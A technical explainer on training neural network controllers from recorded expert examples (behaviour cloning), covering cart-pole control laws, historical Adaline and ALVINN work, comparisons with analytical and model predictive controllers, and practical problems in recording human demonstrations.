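# Training neural network controllers from examples instead of analytical models

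## What it means to specify a controller by examples

A controller, called a policy in robotics papers, is a rule that turns measurements of a machine or process into actions on it. Control engineers call the machine or process the plant. They usually design the controller from an analytical model, a set of equations describing the plant, from which they can derive a control law and prove how it will behave. Since the 1960s, some have instead recorded what a competent operator does in many situations and fitted a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numerical weights, to the records.

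The usual teaching example is a cart with a pole hinged on top. A motor pushes the cart left or right along a short track to keep the pole upright without the cart reaching either end. Four measurements describe the situation: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing.

An open-loop controller takes no measurements and plays back pushes calculated in advance to produce the wanted motion. *Control Applications of Neural Nets*, a set of course slides from Harvey Mudd College, lists problems with this approach: the plant's response may be impossible to invert, the plant may change over time, and the result may be unstable. Open-loop control cannot keep the pole balanced, because even the smallest lean grows by itself. The remedy is feedback, in which the controller measures, acts and measures again. The slides trace feedback to Philon's lamp regulator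 of about 220 BC, in which a float opened a valve whenever the oil ran low.

When a controller runs with feedback, each action changes its next input. Engineers call this closed-loop operation, and they call one complete run a rollout. In pole balancing, a rollout lasts from the release of the pole until it falls or the test ends. Most of the difficulty in training controllers from examples comes from this feedback loop.

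### Deriving the law from equations

Let p be the cart's position, θ the pole's lean from vertical and u the force on the cart, with primes for rates of change. The cart has mass M, and the pole has mass m, half-length l and moment of inertia I about its hinge. Ignoring friction, Newton's laws give two equations:

(M + m) p″ + m l cos θ · θ″ − m l sin θ · (θ′)² = u

m l cos θ · p″ + I θ″ − m g l sin θ = 0

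For small leans, sin θ is close to θ, cos θ is close to 1, and the squared term is negligible. Eliminating p″ then leaves

θ″ = a θ − b u

where a and b are positive constants and a/b = (M + m) g. With no force, θ″ has the same sign as θ, so the pole falls away from vertical. Now try the law u = k₁θ + k₂θ′, which pushes the cart towards the side where the pole is leaning. Substituting it gives

θ″ = −(b k₁ − a) θ − b k₂ θ′

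This is the equation of a damped spring if k₁ is greater than (M + m)g and k₂ is greater than zero. For a one-kilogram cart and a 100-gram pole, k₁ must exceed about 10.8 newtons per radian. The algebra proves that any such k₁, with a positive k₂, returns the pole to vertical from every small lean.

The proof holds only for small leans and only for the system the equations describe, so it does not cover a motor that responds late or a pole that bends. The two-term law would also let the cart coast off the end of the track, so a usable law adds terms for the cart's position and speed. Still, an engineer can see what the proof assumes and check whether those assumptions hold.

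Model predictive control (MPC) uses the equations to define a control law without writing it out as a formula. At each step, the computer takes the current measurements and uses a model of the plant to predict what various sequences of actions would do over a short period, perhaps the next second. It searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost, which might add up lean, distance from the middle of the track and motor effort, and it treats the motor's maximum force and the length of the track as hard limits. It applies only the first action of that sequence, then measures again and repeats the search. Solving an optimisation problem at every step may be too slow for the machine's own computer. MPC is therefore a natural choice for imitation, since engineers can run it in advance without that time limit, record the actions it chooses and fit a fast network to them.

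### Fitting a network to examples

Write x for the controller's input, here the four measurements, and u for the action somebody took in response. The pair (x, u) is one example; older papers say pattern. Whoever or whatever supplies the u is the expert, which may be a person at the controls, an existing controller, or an optimiser such as MPC. With N examples in hand, training looks for weights w that make the average squared difference between the network's output π(x; w) and the expert's action as small as possible:

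E(w) = (1/N) Σ ‖π(xᵢ; w) − uᵢ‖²

For each example in turn, the training program computes the network's output, compares it with the expert's action, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) describes the simplest version, the least-mean-square algorithm of 1960, which adjusts the weights of a single weighted sum to minimise the summed squared error over the training set. In statistics, this is regression. When it is the whole method, with no later correction from the plant, it is called behaviour cloning. Today's robot policies have far more weights, and many are trained with an error measure other than the squared difference, but a large share still start from recorded actions in this way.

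Behaviour cloning differs from learning by trial and error, where no expert supplies the right action and the program has to discover it. UNSW's *BOXES Learning to Control a Pole and Cart*, a set of notes on one such trial-and-error program, counts a trial as a success when the pole stays up for 10,000 time steps. That criterion scores a whole rollout, whereas E(w) measures agreement with the expert one example at a time. E(w) contains no term for the plant, and shuffling the examples does not change its value, even though their original order recorded the pole's motion.

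A network whose form is too simple can fail to reproduce its expert even on the training examples. The early work used the Adaline (adaptive linear neuron), which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. An Adaline can only separate situations that lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. With two yes-or-no inputs it can implement 14 of the 16 possible rules, and with four it can implement 1,882 of 65,536, according to a table in *Pattern Recognition and Classification Using Adaptive Linear Neuron Devices* (McGahan and Treado, 1964), a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School. The designer can get around this limit by recoding the inputs until a flat boundary suffices, or by adding layers. Anderson (1987) compared one-layer and two-layer networks that developed their own strategy for a simulated balancing task, and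 found the second layer critical because it could build new features from the original measurements.

### Where the idea came from

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford started this line of work. Widrow and F. W. Smith published "Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems" in 1964. In *Pattern Recognition and Adaptive Control*, published the same year, Widrow argued that if the state of the plant is written as a pattern, choosing between a push to the left and a push to the right amounts to sorting patterns into two classes. On this view, a machine built to recognise letters could balance a pole.

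McGahan and Treado describe an Adaline that Stanford graduate students trained to balance an inverted pendulum on a motor-driven cart. The students measured four variables, divided each into a handful of levels, and chose a code for each level so that a flat boundary would separate the states that required a push to the left from those that required a push to the right. During training, an existing controller of another type ran the cart and served as the expert, supplying the correct response at every moment. The Adaline adjusted its weights until its output agreed, then took over control of the cart.

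Tolat and Widrow replaced the four measurements with pictures in *An Adaptive "Broom Balancer" with Visual Inputs* (1988). The Harvey Mudd slides give the details. Each input was a pair of 5-by-11-pixel images taken 100 milliseconds apart. One image shows where the pole is, but it takes two to show how fast it is moving. A teacher indicated the force for each pair, and the training used only the force's direction. The controller was a single Adaline with a threshold and 110 weights, one for each pixel in the pair. It trained on 4,225 image pairs and reached an error of 3.4% after 1,000 training cycles.

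Widrow and Lehr report that an Adaline can learn, on average, about twice as many random patterns with random answers as it has weights. For this Adaline, that is roughly 222 patterns, about a nineteenth of the training set. It could not have memorised 4,225 arbitrary answers, so the teacher's pushes must have followed a rule simple enough for a weighted sum of pixels to approximate. Tolat and Widrow explain the pole staying up by generalisation, since the training set held only a fraction of the possible states. Widrow and Lehr define generalisation as a high probability of correct responses to inputs outside the training set. The test used one pole in one simulator, so it does not show how the Adaline would have done with a real camera.

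*Neurocontrollers* (1999) dates neurocontrol as an organised field to 1988. That year, in *A trainable controller based on neural network*, Guez and Selinsky made the general case for controllers that engineers design "by training rather than programming". The trainer could be a person or any system that already achieved the desired performance, so engineers could design a controller "even when no explicit form of a control law is known". In *A trainable neuromorphic controller* they trained on linear, nonlinear, human and "filtered human" models, and in *A neuromorphic controller with a human teacher* they reported that filtering the human's data improved the result significantly.

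Guez and Selinsky's demonstration does not quite support the appealing claim about unknown control laws, because their plant was a simulated cart and pole, for which explicit laws exist. They showed that a network could learn its behaviour from a teacher on a problem engineers could already solve, which is a sensible first test. They did not test whether the method works where no law is available. That is harder to check, because there is no derived controller to compare the network with.

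### Agreement with the expert and behaviour in use

A network with a low E(w) can still be a poor controller. Suppose the expert never lets the pole lean more than half a degree and never pushes with more than 0.2 newtons. A network that always outputs zero then has an average squared error of at most 0.04, which seems low. In closed loop, however, it never pushes the cart, and with the one-kilogram cart and a one-metre pole, a lean of half a degree grows to nearly thirty degrees in a little over a second. A better expert lets the pole lean less, so its records show less about how to recover from a lean.

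A controller can also perform well despite noticeable error on its examples. Tolat and Widrow's Adaline kept the pole up with a residual error on its training set. In a feedback loop, the next push can undo a wrong one, unless the wrong one came at a bad moment. Error on the examples is worth measuring, but it can be small even when performance is terrible, so only a rollout shows whether the pole stays up.

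Coverage is how well the examples represent the situations the controller will meet, including those its own errors cause. The excellent expert's examples lack it. An engineer can list outside conditions in advance, such as a heavier pole or a tilted track, and collect examples for them. The situations that follow from the controller's mistakes are harder to plan for because they depend on the weights, which are unknown before training. A difference between the situations in the examples and those met in use is called distribution shift, and a controller in closed loop can cause it even when outside conditions stay the same. A slightly wrong push makes the pole lean in a way the expert never allowed, and the network's output is even less reliable there. This growth of small errors is called compounding error.

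In 1964, McGahan and Treado described the underlying difficulty for patterns in general. They noted that the only way to ensure that an Adaline classifies every possible input correctly is to train it on every possible input, and a look-up table could then replace the network. Training on fewer inputs relies on new inputs being similar to old ones. They tried to define similarity by the number of pattern elements that differ, but observed that a pattern and its shifted copy would then count as dissimilar. They concluded that the ability to recognise similar patterns depends in a very complex way on the training set and the weights. For a controller, this means that someone has to decide the operating domain, the stated set of conditions in which the controller is permitted to act, and argue that the examples support it, because the training procedure does not set the limits of that domain.

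### What "instead of analytical models" means

Developing a controller from examples can still involve equations. The Harvey Mudd slides stress that Tolat and Widrow used none to obtain their controller, but they tested it in simulation, and a simulator of a cart and pole computes the pole's motion from equations like the pair above. When MPC is the expert, it computes every recorded action using a model of the plant. The equations can be absent altogether only when people operate a real machine to provide the examples and engineers also test the network on that machine.

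The designer gives up the derivation, and with it the proof. For the two-term law, the condition that k₁ exceed (M + m) g determines what happens after every small lean, including leans nobody has tried. Minimising E(w) gives a network its weights but no comparable condition. This is true even if the expert was a controller with its own proof, because that proof covers the expert's actions, and the network's actions differ from them by amounts that training has measured only at the examples. An engineer may still be able to prove something about the finished network, but that takes new work and a model of the plant.

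## Deciding between examples and an analytical model

Training from examples gives up the ready-made proof that an analytical model can offer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well engineers can specify the plant, the task and the machine's operating limits, and on how serious a failure would be.

### What examples offer

People can often do a task without being able to say how. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, a small network that steered Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab van from camera images after training on a human driver's steering. Pomerleau writes that a programmer would otherwise have to decide which image features matter for each kind of road, write detectors for them, and devise a rule that turns their positions into a steering direction. Training does all of this at once because it uses the error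 in the steering direction to adjust every weight in the network, including those that pick out features. ALVINN's middle layer developed detectors for painted lines on lined roads, and for road edges and road-shaped areas of similar brightness on single-lane roads.

Camera input makes an analytical design harder because the equations use positions and speeds, which must first be extracted from the pixels. Pan, Cheng and colleagues, in *Deep AutoRally*, trained a network to drive a 22-kilogram model car around a dirt track using camera images, wheel speeds and inertial measurements. The car averaged about 6 metres per second. One of their experts was an MPC that could use sensors the finished network didn't need, such as GPS. For obstacle avoidance they used a human driver, since they found it hard to specify a cost function for an MPC that takes images as input. However, a network can reproduce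 a better-equipped expert's action only if its own inputs contain the information that the action depended on.

Some plants are also hard to describe in equations. *High-Precision and High-Efficiency Trajectory Tracking for Excavators Based on Closed-Loop Dynamics* (2025) notes that model-based excavator control needs precise models of the machine's motion and its hydraulic drive, which adds cost and makes the controller harder to transfer. An operator's recorded actions compensate for a slow valve, so a network fitted to them needs no equation for the valve.

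Physics that is hard to model is a reason to use data, but the data need not come from an operator. *Precision at Speed* (2026) describes an excavator controller that fits a predictive model to data collected from the machine itself, then plans over a short future, as MPC does. In simulated driving, however, Pan and colleagues found that imitating an expert took less data than learning a model of the car for planning.

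A network also takes little computation to run. It does the same arithmetic for every input, so the time per action is fixed, whereas an optimiser that searches until its answer is good enough takes longer in some situations than in others. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang, 2026) compares ten controllers on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The vehicle needs a new action every twentieth of a second, and for each one the MPC tries 256 sequences of 20 steps, twice, for a total of 10,240 predicted steps. The smallest network in the study has 126 adjustable numbers.

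In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) name speed and constant run time as core reasons for training neural networks to imitate MPC. They also find that only a few of these networks have run on hardware, including controllers for power electronics and for production-grade car electronics.

### What examples leave out

In MPC, the length of the cart's track is a number in the program, which an engineer can edit if someone shortens the track. A set of examples shows only that the cart never went beyond a certain point. Training can't distinguish whether the track ended there or the operator preferred to stay near the middle. If the track is shortened, an engineer using examples may have to ask the expert for new ones.

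A written goal can still be incomplete. The cost function in Chin and colleagues' MPC has terms for tracking, attitude, speed and effort but none for the one-metre minimum distance from the pipeline, and the vehicle came closer than that in two of 30 runs. An engineer can find that omission by reading the cost function, whereas an omission in a set of examples is harder to spot.

The training error constrains the network's output only at the examples. In 2004, Anavatti, Young and Pischery trained a network to imitate an H-infinity controller for automatic landing (*An Experience with the Neural Network for Auto-Landing System of an Aircraft*). Engineers derive an H-infinity controller from a model of the plant and a stated uncertainty about that model, so that it stabilises every plant within the uncertainty. The team wanted to replace the controller with a network because H-infinity controllers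 can be too complex for practical use.

The first network received only the aircraft's distance from the glide slope, the straight line it should follow down. Training never reached the target error, however many neurons the network had, because the same distance could require different commands at different moments. The second network instead received the change in airspeed and the flight-path angle, with examples from a landing that began 70 metres from the slope. It fitted the examples well and reproduced that landing closely. From a different starting distance, the aircraft flew a path of exactly the same shape and ended up parallel to the slope, 30 metres away. Neither input contained the distance, so the network had learned only the correction for the original landing.

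Networks given the starting distance as an added input and trained on three starts still performed badly from other starts. The final networks also received the distance added up over time, and were trained on starts every ten metres from 100 metres on one side of the slope to 100 metres on the other.

A good fit does not guarantee stability either, because stability depends on how steeply the push rises with the lean, while E(w) measures only the difference between the pushes. For the earlier cart and pole, k₁ must exceed about 10.8. Suppose the expert's k₁ is 12, the network behaves like a law with k₁ equal to 10, and both respond identically to the pole's speed. For leans of up to half a degree, their pushes differ by less than 0.02 newtons, so the squared error stays below 0.0004. Yet the expert returns the pole to vertical, while the network lets it fall because b k₁ − a is negative.

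An analytical model is easier to update when the plant changes. If someone fits a 500-gram pole, an engineer with equations changes one number and gets a new minimum for k₁, about 14.7 newtons per radian. Examples recorded with the light pole show only how the expert balanced that pole. Rescaling them would require the equations that training from examples was meant to avoid, so the expert has to balance the new pole and supply new examples.

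### Comparisons with numbers

Pomerleau compared ALVINN with Ernst Dickmanns's system, the best-known hand-built driver of its day. Dickmanns's system used special hardware and software to track features that its programmers had chosen, such as painted lines, and drove at up to 60 miles per hour on the German autobahn. ALVINN reached 20 miles per hour, but it drove on a dirt access road, a paved bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined two-lane highway, for up to half a mile each. Pomerleau concluded that Dickmanns had gained speed by giving up generality.

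The difference in driving speed is weak evidence about the controllers, because the Navlab's hydraulic drive could not go faster than 20 miles per hour. ALVINN processed 25 images a second, about twice the rate of Dickmanns's system. Each ALVINN network had a narrow range, as Dickmanns's system did, and Pomerleau trained a separate one for each kind of road. Only the training method was general, and it needed about five minutes of human driving where Dickmanns's approach needed new programming. Nobody drove the two systems on the same road.

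Anavatti and colleagues did test both controllers on the same plant, in simulation. They scaled all the parameters in the aircraft's equations of motion up or down together and measured how far from the glide slope the aircraft was at touchdown, with half a metre as the largest acceptable gap. The networks had trained only on the unchanged aircraft. One had 10 neurons in each hidden layer and the other had 11. The worst gaps, in metres, were:

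| Change in plant | H-infinity controller | 10-neuron network | 11-neuron network |
|---|---|---|---|
| −17% | not given | not given | 24.41 |
| −16% | 0.43 | 7.54 | 0.10 |
| −10% | 0.52 | 2.17 | 0.14 |
| None | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| +5% | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| +8% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| +10% | 1.28 | 1.40 | 1.04 |

Anavatti and colleagues conclude that the 11-neuron network performed better than the H-infinity controller it imitated, and they attribute this to generalisation. The network stayed within their half-metre limit from −16% to +8%, while the H-infinity controller exceeded the limit at −10% and +5%. But it did so by only 16 and 6 millimetres, and it was within the limit again at −16%.

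The network's own failure was much larger. Its worst gap rose from 10 centimetres at −16%, where nothing in the results suggested a coming failure, to 24 metres at −17%. The average gap at −17% was 1.27 metres with a standard deviation of 5.56 metres, which is about what one disastrous landing among some twenty good ones would produce.

The 10-neuron network's result makes it doubtful that generalisation explains the better network's tolerance of changes to the aircraft. The 10-neuron network learned from the same expert and the same examples, yet it missed by more than two metres at −10%. Neither network was trained to handle such changes, so the better one's tolerance looks like a lucky result of how it fitted the examples, and an engineer could discover it only by testing.

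The H-infinity controller and the 11-neuron network performed almost equally well under disturbance. The team added random signals to the elevator, the surface that pitches the aircraft, and compared each flight with an undisturbed one. With disturbances at half the elevator's current amplitude, the standard deviation of the difference was 0.83 metres for the H-infinity controller and 0.84 metres for the network. The average shift was 0.03 metres for the H-infinity controller and 0.12 metres for the network. All these flights began 50 metres from the slope, so the comparison does not cover the network's full range of starting positions.

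Chin and colleagues recently compared a cloned network with its expert, a PID controller, which acts on the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The clone was the 126-number network, fitted to 15 episodes of the PID's behaviour. Both completed all 30 randomised runs, with average errors in distance from the pipeline of 0.211 metres for the clone and 0.215 for the PID. The clone also reproduced the PID's sustained yaw-rate oscillation. Two controllers trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, cut the error to 0.142 and 0.146 metres. Cloning copied both the expert's performance and its faults, on a plant and route much like those in the examples.

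Comparisons that favour learning often do so partly because less care went into the analytical controller. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with a geometric controller, an explicit law derived from the equations of flight, on a simulated quadrotor. Earlier studies had typically trained the network on the objective and flight paths used in the test, but had tuned the geometric controller's gains by hand for hovering and often given it no information about the path ahead.

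Once Kunapuli and colleagues gave both controllers the same objective, data and path information, the average position error was 0.119 metres for the network and 0.158 metres for the geometric controller. The network recovered faster from a large initial error, but the geometric controller settled to a smaller final error. The faster recovery mattered when the team gave the quadrotor an arm and had it catch balls. With 0.79 seconds to reach the ball, the network caught 65% and the geometric controller 30%. With 1.99 seconds, they caught 99% and 97%.

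The same study tested how the controllers handled changes to the plant. When the team varied mass, inertia and thrust within a 20% range, the error of a network trained without that variation rose only to 0.124 metres. When they added the motors' dynamics and limits, a network trained without them had an error of 0.856 metres, against 0.234 for the geometric controller. Retraining reduced the network's error to 0.164 metres, and retuning reduced the geometric controller's to 0.183. A network can evidently tolerate changes in the plant's parameters and still fail when the plant's equations include a term that was missing in training.

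These networks learned by trial and error in simulation, so the figures do not directly measure training from examples. There is little reason to expect a cloned network to do better on an unfamiliar plant, since trial and error gives a controller practice in situations that its own mistakes cause.

Evidence from real machines is scarcer. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026), a reinforcement-learning controller and a model predictive controller (MPC) each balanced a real skid-steer loader, a compact construction vehicle, while its arm moved. The two performed comparably. If engineers can model a plant well enough to run MPC, learning is an alternative but often not a clear improvement.

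### Combining the two

An engineer can also combine a trained network with an analytical model. In a common arrangement, the network chooses a target, such as a position for each joint of a robot arm, and a model-based controller makes the fast corrections that bring the machine there. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that slow planning and rapid correction can coexist as long as their outputs remain consistent. The machine and its surroundings keep moving while the computer works out a target, so the target can be out of date by the time it is ready.

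The low-level controller also affects how well the network learns. *Tune to Learn* (2026) tested behaviour cloning with different gains in the controller beneath the network. It replayed the same tasks under each setting and kept only the successful runs, so the outcomes matched while the recorded actions differed. Cloning worked best with compliant, overdamped gains, which make the controller yield under load and approach its target without overshooting. An engineer who chooses gains for accuracy alone, before anyone records examples, may therefore make the network's task harder. The gains also change how the robot feels to its operator.

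Heydari Shahna, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IL-ACT*, designed a fuller combination for a simulated 30-ton excavator. Ten times a second, a network with about 103,000 weights proposes a speed for each of four joints. The team first trained it on records of human operators, then refined it on actions from a computed teacher. A feedback controller adds a correction based on the measured distance between the bucket's tip and where it should be. An estimator compares the joints' actual motion with the motion that a simple model predicts, and works out a gain g and a bias b for each joint. The combined command is

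u = (u_network + u_feedback − b) / g

If a joint moves at only 80% of the predicted speed, g falls towards 0.8 and the controller increases the command to compensate. Some changes in the plant therefore again require only a new parameter, which the controller estimates while running. A governor restores the explicit limits that examples lack. It caps speed and acceleration, and for joints with a finite range it keeps the commanded speed low enough for the joint to stop before the end.

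The team also designed the network to output a command of exactly zero at the goal and at rest, which training on examples would have achieved only approximately. They run the network twice, once on the real inputs and once on inputs that describe the same pose with no error and no motion, and subtract the second output from the first. At the goal and at rest, the two sets of inputs are identical, so the outputs cancel whatever the network's weights are.

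With sensor noise, the network's average tracking error was 27.67% lower than the error when the computed teacher replaced it and the feedback stayed the same. Switching the estimator on instead of leaving it frozen lowered the error by 22.44%. It is less clear how much the human operators contributed, because starting from weights trained on their records had mixed effects. The mathematical analysis proves only that the estimates and the feedback stay bounded, and that the joint commands respect their limits whenever the governor can find an admissible command. It does not prove that the bucket follows its path, so that has to be tested.

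Alternatively, the engineer can keep the equations for the main prediction and train a network to predict only the effects that nobody could derive. Schoellig and colleagues give the example of off-road driving, where a learned model predicts how the terrain will disturb the vehicle.

When the rows of the table below support different choices, the consequences of failure and the need for proof should usually decide, because having many examples cannot make up for a missing guarantee.

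| Question | Favours an analytical model | Favours examples | Favours a combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do engineers know of the plant? | Their equations match its measured behaviour | They cannot model its main effects well, or the input is raw images | They can model the joints or motors, but not the surroundings |
| What can an expert demonstrate? | Little, or only with information the network will lack | The whole task, including recovery from mistakes | Where the machine should go, but not the fast corrections |
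| What does a failure cost? | Injury or the loss of the machine | A stop and another attempt | Serious damage, which a separate limiter can act in time to prevent |
| What must the engineer prove? | Stability across a stated range of plants | Nothing that tests cannot show | Limits on position, speed or force, with tests for the rest |

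## Recording examples from human operators

Engineers record a person performing the task from start to finish, and robotics papers call each recording a demonstration. A 25-second demonstration logged 20 times a second yields 500 examples. A successful demonstration can still yield bad examples, because the person may have acted on something the inputs do not contain, or on something that happened half a second earlier.

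### Choosing and aligning the signals

The log has to contain every signal the finished controller will use. It helps to record extra signals too, since missing readings can't be added later. Rates of change are easy to forget, although a network can often estimate them from successive readings. In the mid-1990s, Nechyba and Xu, in *Human Skill Transfer*, recorded people balancing a simulated pole with a computer mouse, whose position set the force on the cart. They gave each network the cart's speed and the last ten pole angles, taken a hundredth of a second apart. In a simple network fitted to one operator, the most important angles were the newest, the one four steps back and the one nine steps back, which together gave an estimate of how fast the pole was turning.

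Sensor readings also reach the computer with different delays. A camera image may take a tenth of a second to arrive and a joint reading only a few milliseconds, so a logger that pairs the latest arrivals combines measurements taken at different times. Engineers can prevent this by using a shared clock to record when each measurement was taken. They still need to know how long each signal will take to reach the finished controller, and to train it with the same delays.

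The machine adds its own lag between command and motion. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to estimate this lag by predicting the motion from earlier commands, trying every delay from 0 to 30 steps, and keeping the delay with the smallest prediction error on held-out records.

Finally, a given reading has to mean the same thing throughout the log. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, examines what happens when robots differ in which joint position counts as zero. A robot whose zero was wrong during use failed in all 30 trials. Training on records with mixed zeros gave 66.7% success if some of the records matched the zero of the robot in use, and 26.7% if none did. Random offsets did not cancel out, even when they averaged zero.

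### What each means of recording captures

| Means of recording | What it captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's own controls | The exact commands, under real loads | What the operator feels, hears and sees from the seat |
| Remote operation | The exact commands and the machine's own sensor readings | Most of the operator's sense of touch |
| Guiding the robot by hand | The path, chosen by someone who can feel the contact | The commands, which engineers must reconstruct |
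| Handheld gripper with a camera | Hand movement, grip and a close view, in almost any place | The robot's commands and the limits of its arm |
| Instrumented glove | The bend of each finger | Commands for a robot hand, and contact force unless the glove measures it |
| Plain video | How objects and people move | Actions and forces |

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that remote operation remains common in robotics because the data match what the robot can physically do. However, every hour of recording occupies both a robot and a person, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the data is useful for training. The Maniformer team's operators worked at a screen for about 62 minutes before feeling discomfort, but for only 19 minutes in a virtual-reality headset. On tasks with much contact, making the robot yield under load raised the operators' success rate from 80–87%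 to 100%, which suggests that compliance makes up for some of the operators' missing sense of touch.

In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) compared hand guiding with two forms of remote operation. One person practised all the methods equally, then gave 100 demonstrations of each task with each method. Networks trained on the hand-guided demonstrations did best at opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but fell behind at pressing down a sanitiser pump.

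Hand guiding recorded only the positions of the robot's hand, not the commands needed to push down the pump. The team replayed those positions as commands to obtain the actions, but the first replay failed. This robot presses harder the further its commanded position lies beyond its actual one, so pushing the pump down requires a command some way below the pump. Adding the position error from the first replay to the next set of commands got the pump down, but the resulting actions were jerky, and the network had to learn from them.

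Methods that need no robot allow recording in many more places. Xiaomi gathered over 100,000 hours with handheld grippers in more than 1,700 settings, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*. A person's arm can make movements that a robot's cannot, so Xiaomi also trained on recordings from real robots. Recorded movements must be mapped to robot commands, and Gao and colleagues call this mapping action correspondence. Gloves raise the same problem for each finger, since robot hands differ from human ones in size and often in the number of fingers.

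Plain video does not record the action u needed for each pair (x, u), so behaviour cloning cannot use it directly. A network can still learn from video how scenes change. The Decoder reports that Orca, a model from the Chinese research institute BAAI, learned from 125,000 hours of unlabelled video and matched a specialised robot model on five tasks.

### Information missing from the log

A driver sees the tail light of the car in front and slows down. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this example to show how cloning fails when the recorded data omit the tail light. A network trained on these data can match how often the driver brakes, but it cannot determine when to brake.

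Maniformer reports the same fault on a real two-armed robot. The operators chose an arm using cues outside the recorded camera views, and a network trained on their demonstrations picked the correct arm half the time, no better than guessing. Operators then worked without a direct view of the scene and searched with the robot's cameras as part of the demonstration. Training on these demonstrations raised accuracy to 100%.

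One symptom of missing inputs is a training error that stops falling however large the network or the set of examples, as happened with the first network in Anavatti and colleagues' landing study. Watching the operator won't reveal the cause. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) points out that demonstrations can be consistent with what the operator sees yet look inconsistent in the network's inputs. A simple check is to have somebody do the task from the logged signals alone. If that person can't choose the right action, the network probably can't either.

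### Late reactions

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second when its driver sees an obstacle 30 metres ahead. The driver's foot reaches the brake half a second later, when the obstacle is 25 metres away. At ten records a second, the log has five examples in which the obstacle is visible but the action labelled correct is to keep going. A network fitted to these examples brakes at 25 metres at best, and its own computing time adds further delay, so in rollouts the controller takes the right actions but consistently late.

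Shifting every logged action half a second earlier would pair the braking with the view that prompted it. *FABG* (2025) describes a robot that interacts with people and offsets its actions to compensate for several delays at once, including those from the operator, the computer and the communication link.

Shifting the recorded actions earlier by a fixed amount works only if the delay is constant and the operator is reacting to events. Skilled operators often anticipate events instead. For example, someone balancing a pole pushes for the lean they expect a moment later, so shifting those pushes earlier would make the network act too soon. An operator's attention also varies. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) deals with people who supervise a robot and take over when it goes wrong. It models a distracted expert as someone who responds only to critical errors or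 not at all, which no single shift can correct.

In remote operation, the equipment causes some of the delay between the operator's movement and the visible response. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* recommends keeping the total delay below about 100 milliseconds. Measuring only computing time can understate the delay, because a smoothing filter that runs in under a millisecond may delay the motion by more than 200 milliseconds.

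Engineers can also model the operator. In Guez and Selinsky's experiment with a human teacher, the filter that improved the cart-and-pole controller was a dynamic model of the teacher, which describes how the person's responses develop over time. The filter may have helped by separating the person's intended control from the lag and unsteadiness of the hand. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one simple plant, and the accuracy of the operator model limits how well such a filter can work.

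Nechyba and Xu found that about three-quarters of the people who tried to balance their simulated pole could not keep it up for 30 seconds, mainly because they overreacted and the force they could apply was too limited to correct large errors. Five people succeeded, and the team fitted networks to each of them. For an operator nicknamed Groucho, a network with one hidden unit brought the pole smoothly to rest, while one with eleven kept it rocking in a pattern closer to his own. The smaller network had filtered out part of his behaviour, and rollouts are needed to determine whether that part was a bad habit or a useful strategy.

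### When operators disagree

The successful operators also differed from one another. A person who had repeatedly failed learned to balance the pole by following advice from the network fitted to Curly, another of the five. His later pushes matched Curly's networks better than they matched anyone else's networks, with an average error of 2.96 against 3.23 to 6.95. Each person had a recognisable way of balancing, which causes problems when engineers pool examples from several people.

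Take a vehicle approaching a post. Let the action u be the distance in metres by which it passes to the right of the post's centre, with negative values for the left, and suppose it needs at least 0.6 metres on either side to avoid a collision. One operator always passes a metre to the left, the other a metre to the right, and each supplies half the examples. If the network outputs π in this situation, its average squared error is

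E = ½(π + 1)² + ½(π − 1)² = π² + 1

The error E is smallest at π = 0, which steers the vehicle straight into the post. E is 1 there, but 2 for always passing on the left, so training produces a controller that hits the post. Even if 70% of the examples pass on the left, the best output is −0.4, which still hits it. The average clears the post only if at least 80% of the examples pass on the same side.

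The remedy is a network that outputs a probability distribution over actions. A common choice is a mixture of bell curves, for which the network supplies the centres, widths and weights. With two equally weighted curves of width s, the distribution at the post is

p(u) = ½ N(u; −1, s²) + ½ N(u; 1, s²)

where N(u; m, s²) is a bell curve centred on m. Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by minimising

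L(w) = −(1/N) Σ ln p(uᵢ | xᵢ; w)

With s = 0.1, the mixture gives each recorded action a probability density of about 2.0. The best single bell curve, centred on the post with a width of 1, gives each only 0.24. Training therefore favours the mixture, which puts almost no probability on a collision.

The controller must then choose one of the peaks or draw a random action from the distribution. Taking the distribution's average would cause the collision again. Drawing a new action at every step might send the vehicle left, then right. Choosing several actions together reduces that risk. Li and colleagues trained networks that predict 16 actions and carry out the first eight before predicting again.

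Diffusion policies are networks that represent a distribution of actions without bell curves. During training, the program adds random noise to a recorded action and trains the network to predict that noise. To choose an action, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in steps. If the action has reached 0.8 and little noise remains, it most likely came from 1, a pass on the right, so the next step moves it towards 1. The training error is still a squared difference, but between the added noise and the predicted noise, so it does not force the final action to be an average.

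Predicting a probability distribution over actions does not make up for information missing from the network's inputs. If operators chose an arm using a cue that was not recorded, the network can at best give each arm a probability of one half, and it will pick the wrong one half the time. The log would look the same if the operators had chosen arbitrarily, with different actions for apparently identical inputs, so engineers have to ask them why they acted differently.

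### Copying the previous action

Most actions in a log are the same as the one before. If a driver brakes for three seconds in every thirty, and the log has ten records a second, the action changes twice in 300 steps. A network that repeats the previous action matches the driver 99.3% of the time. If the same network controls the car in closed loop and starts without braking, it never brakes.

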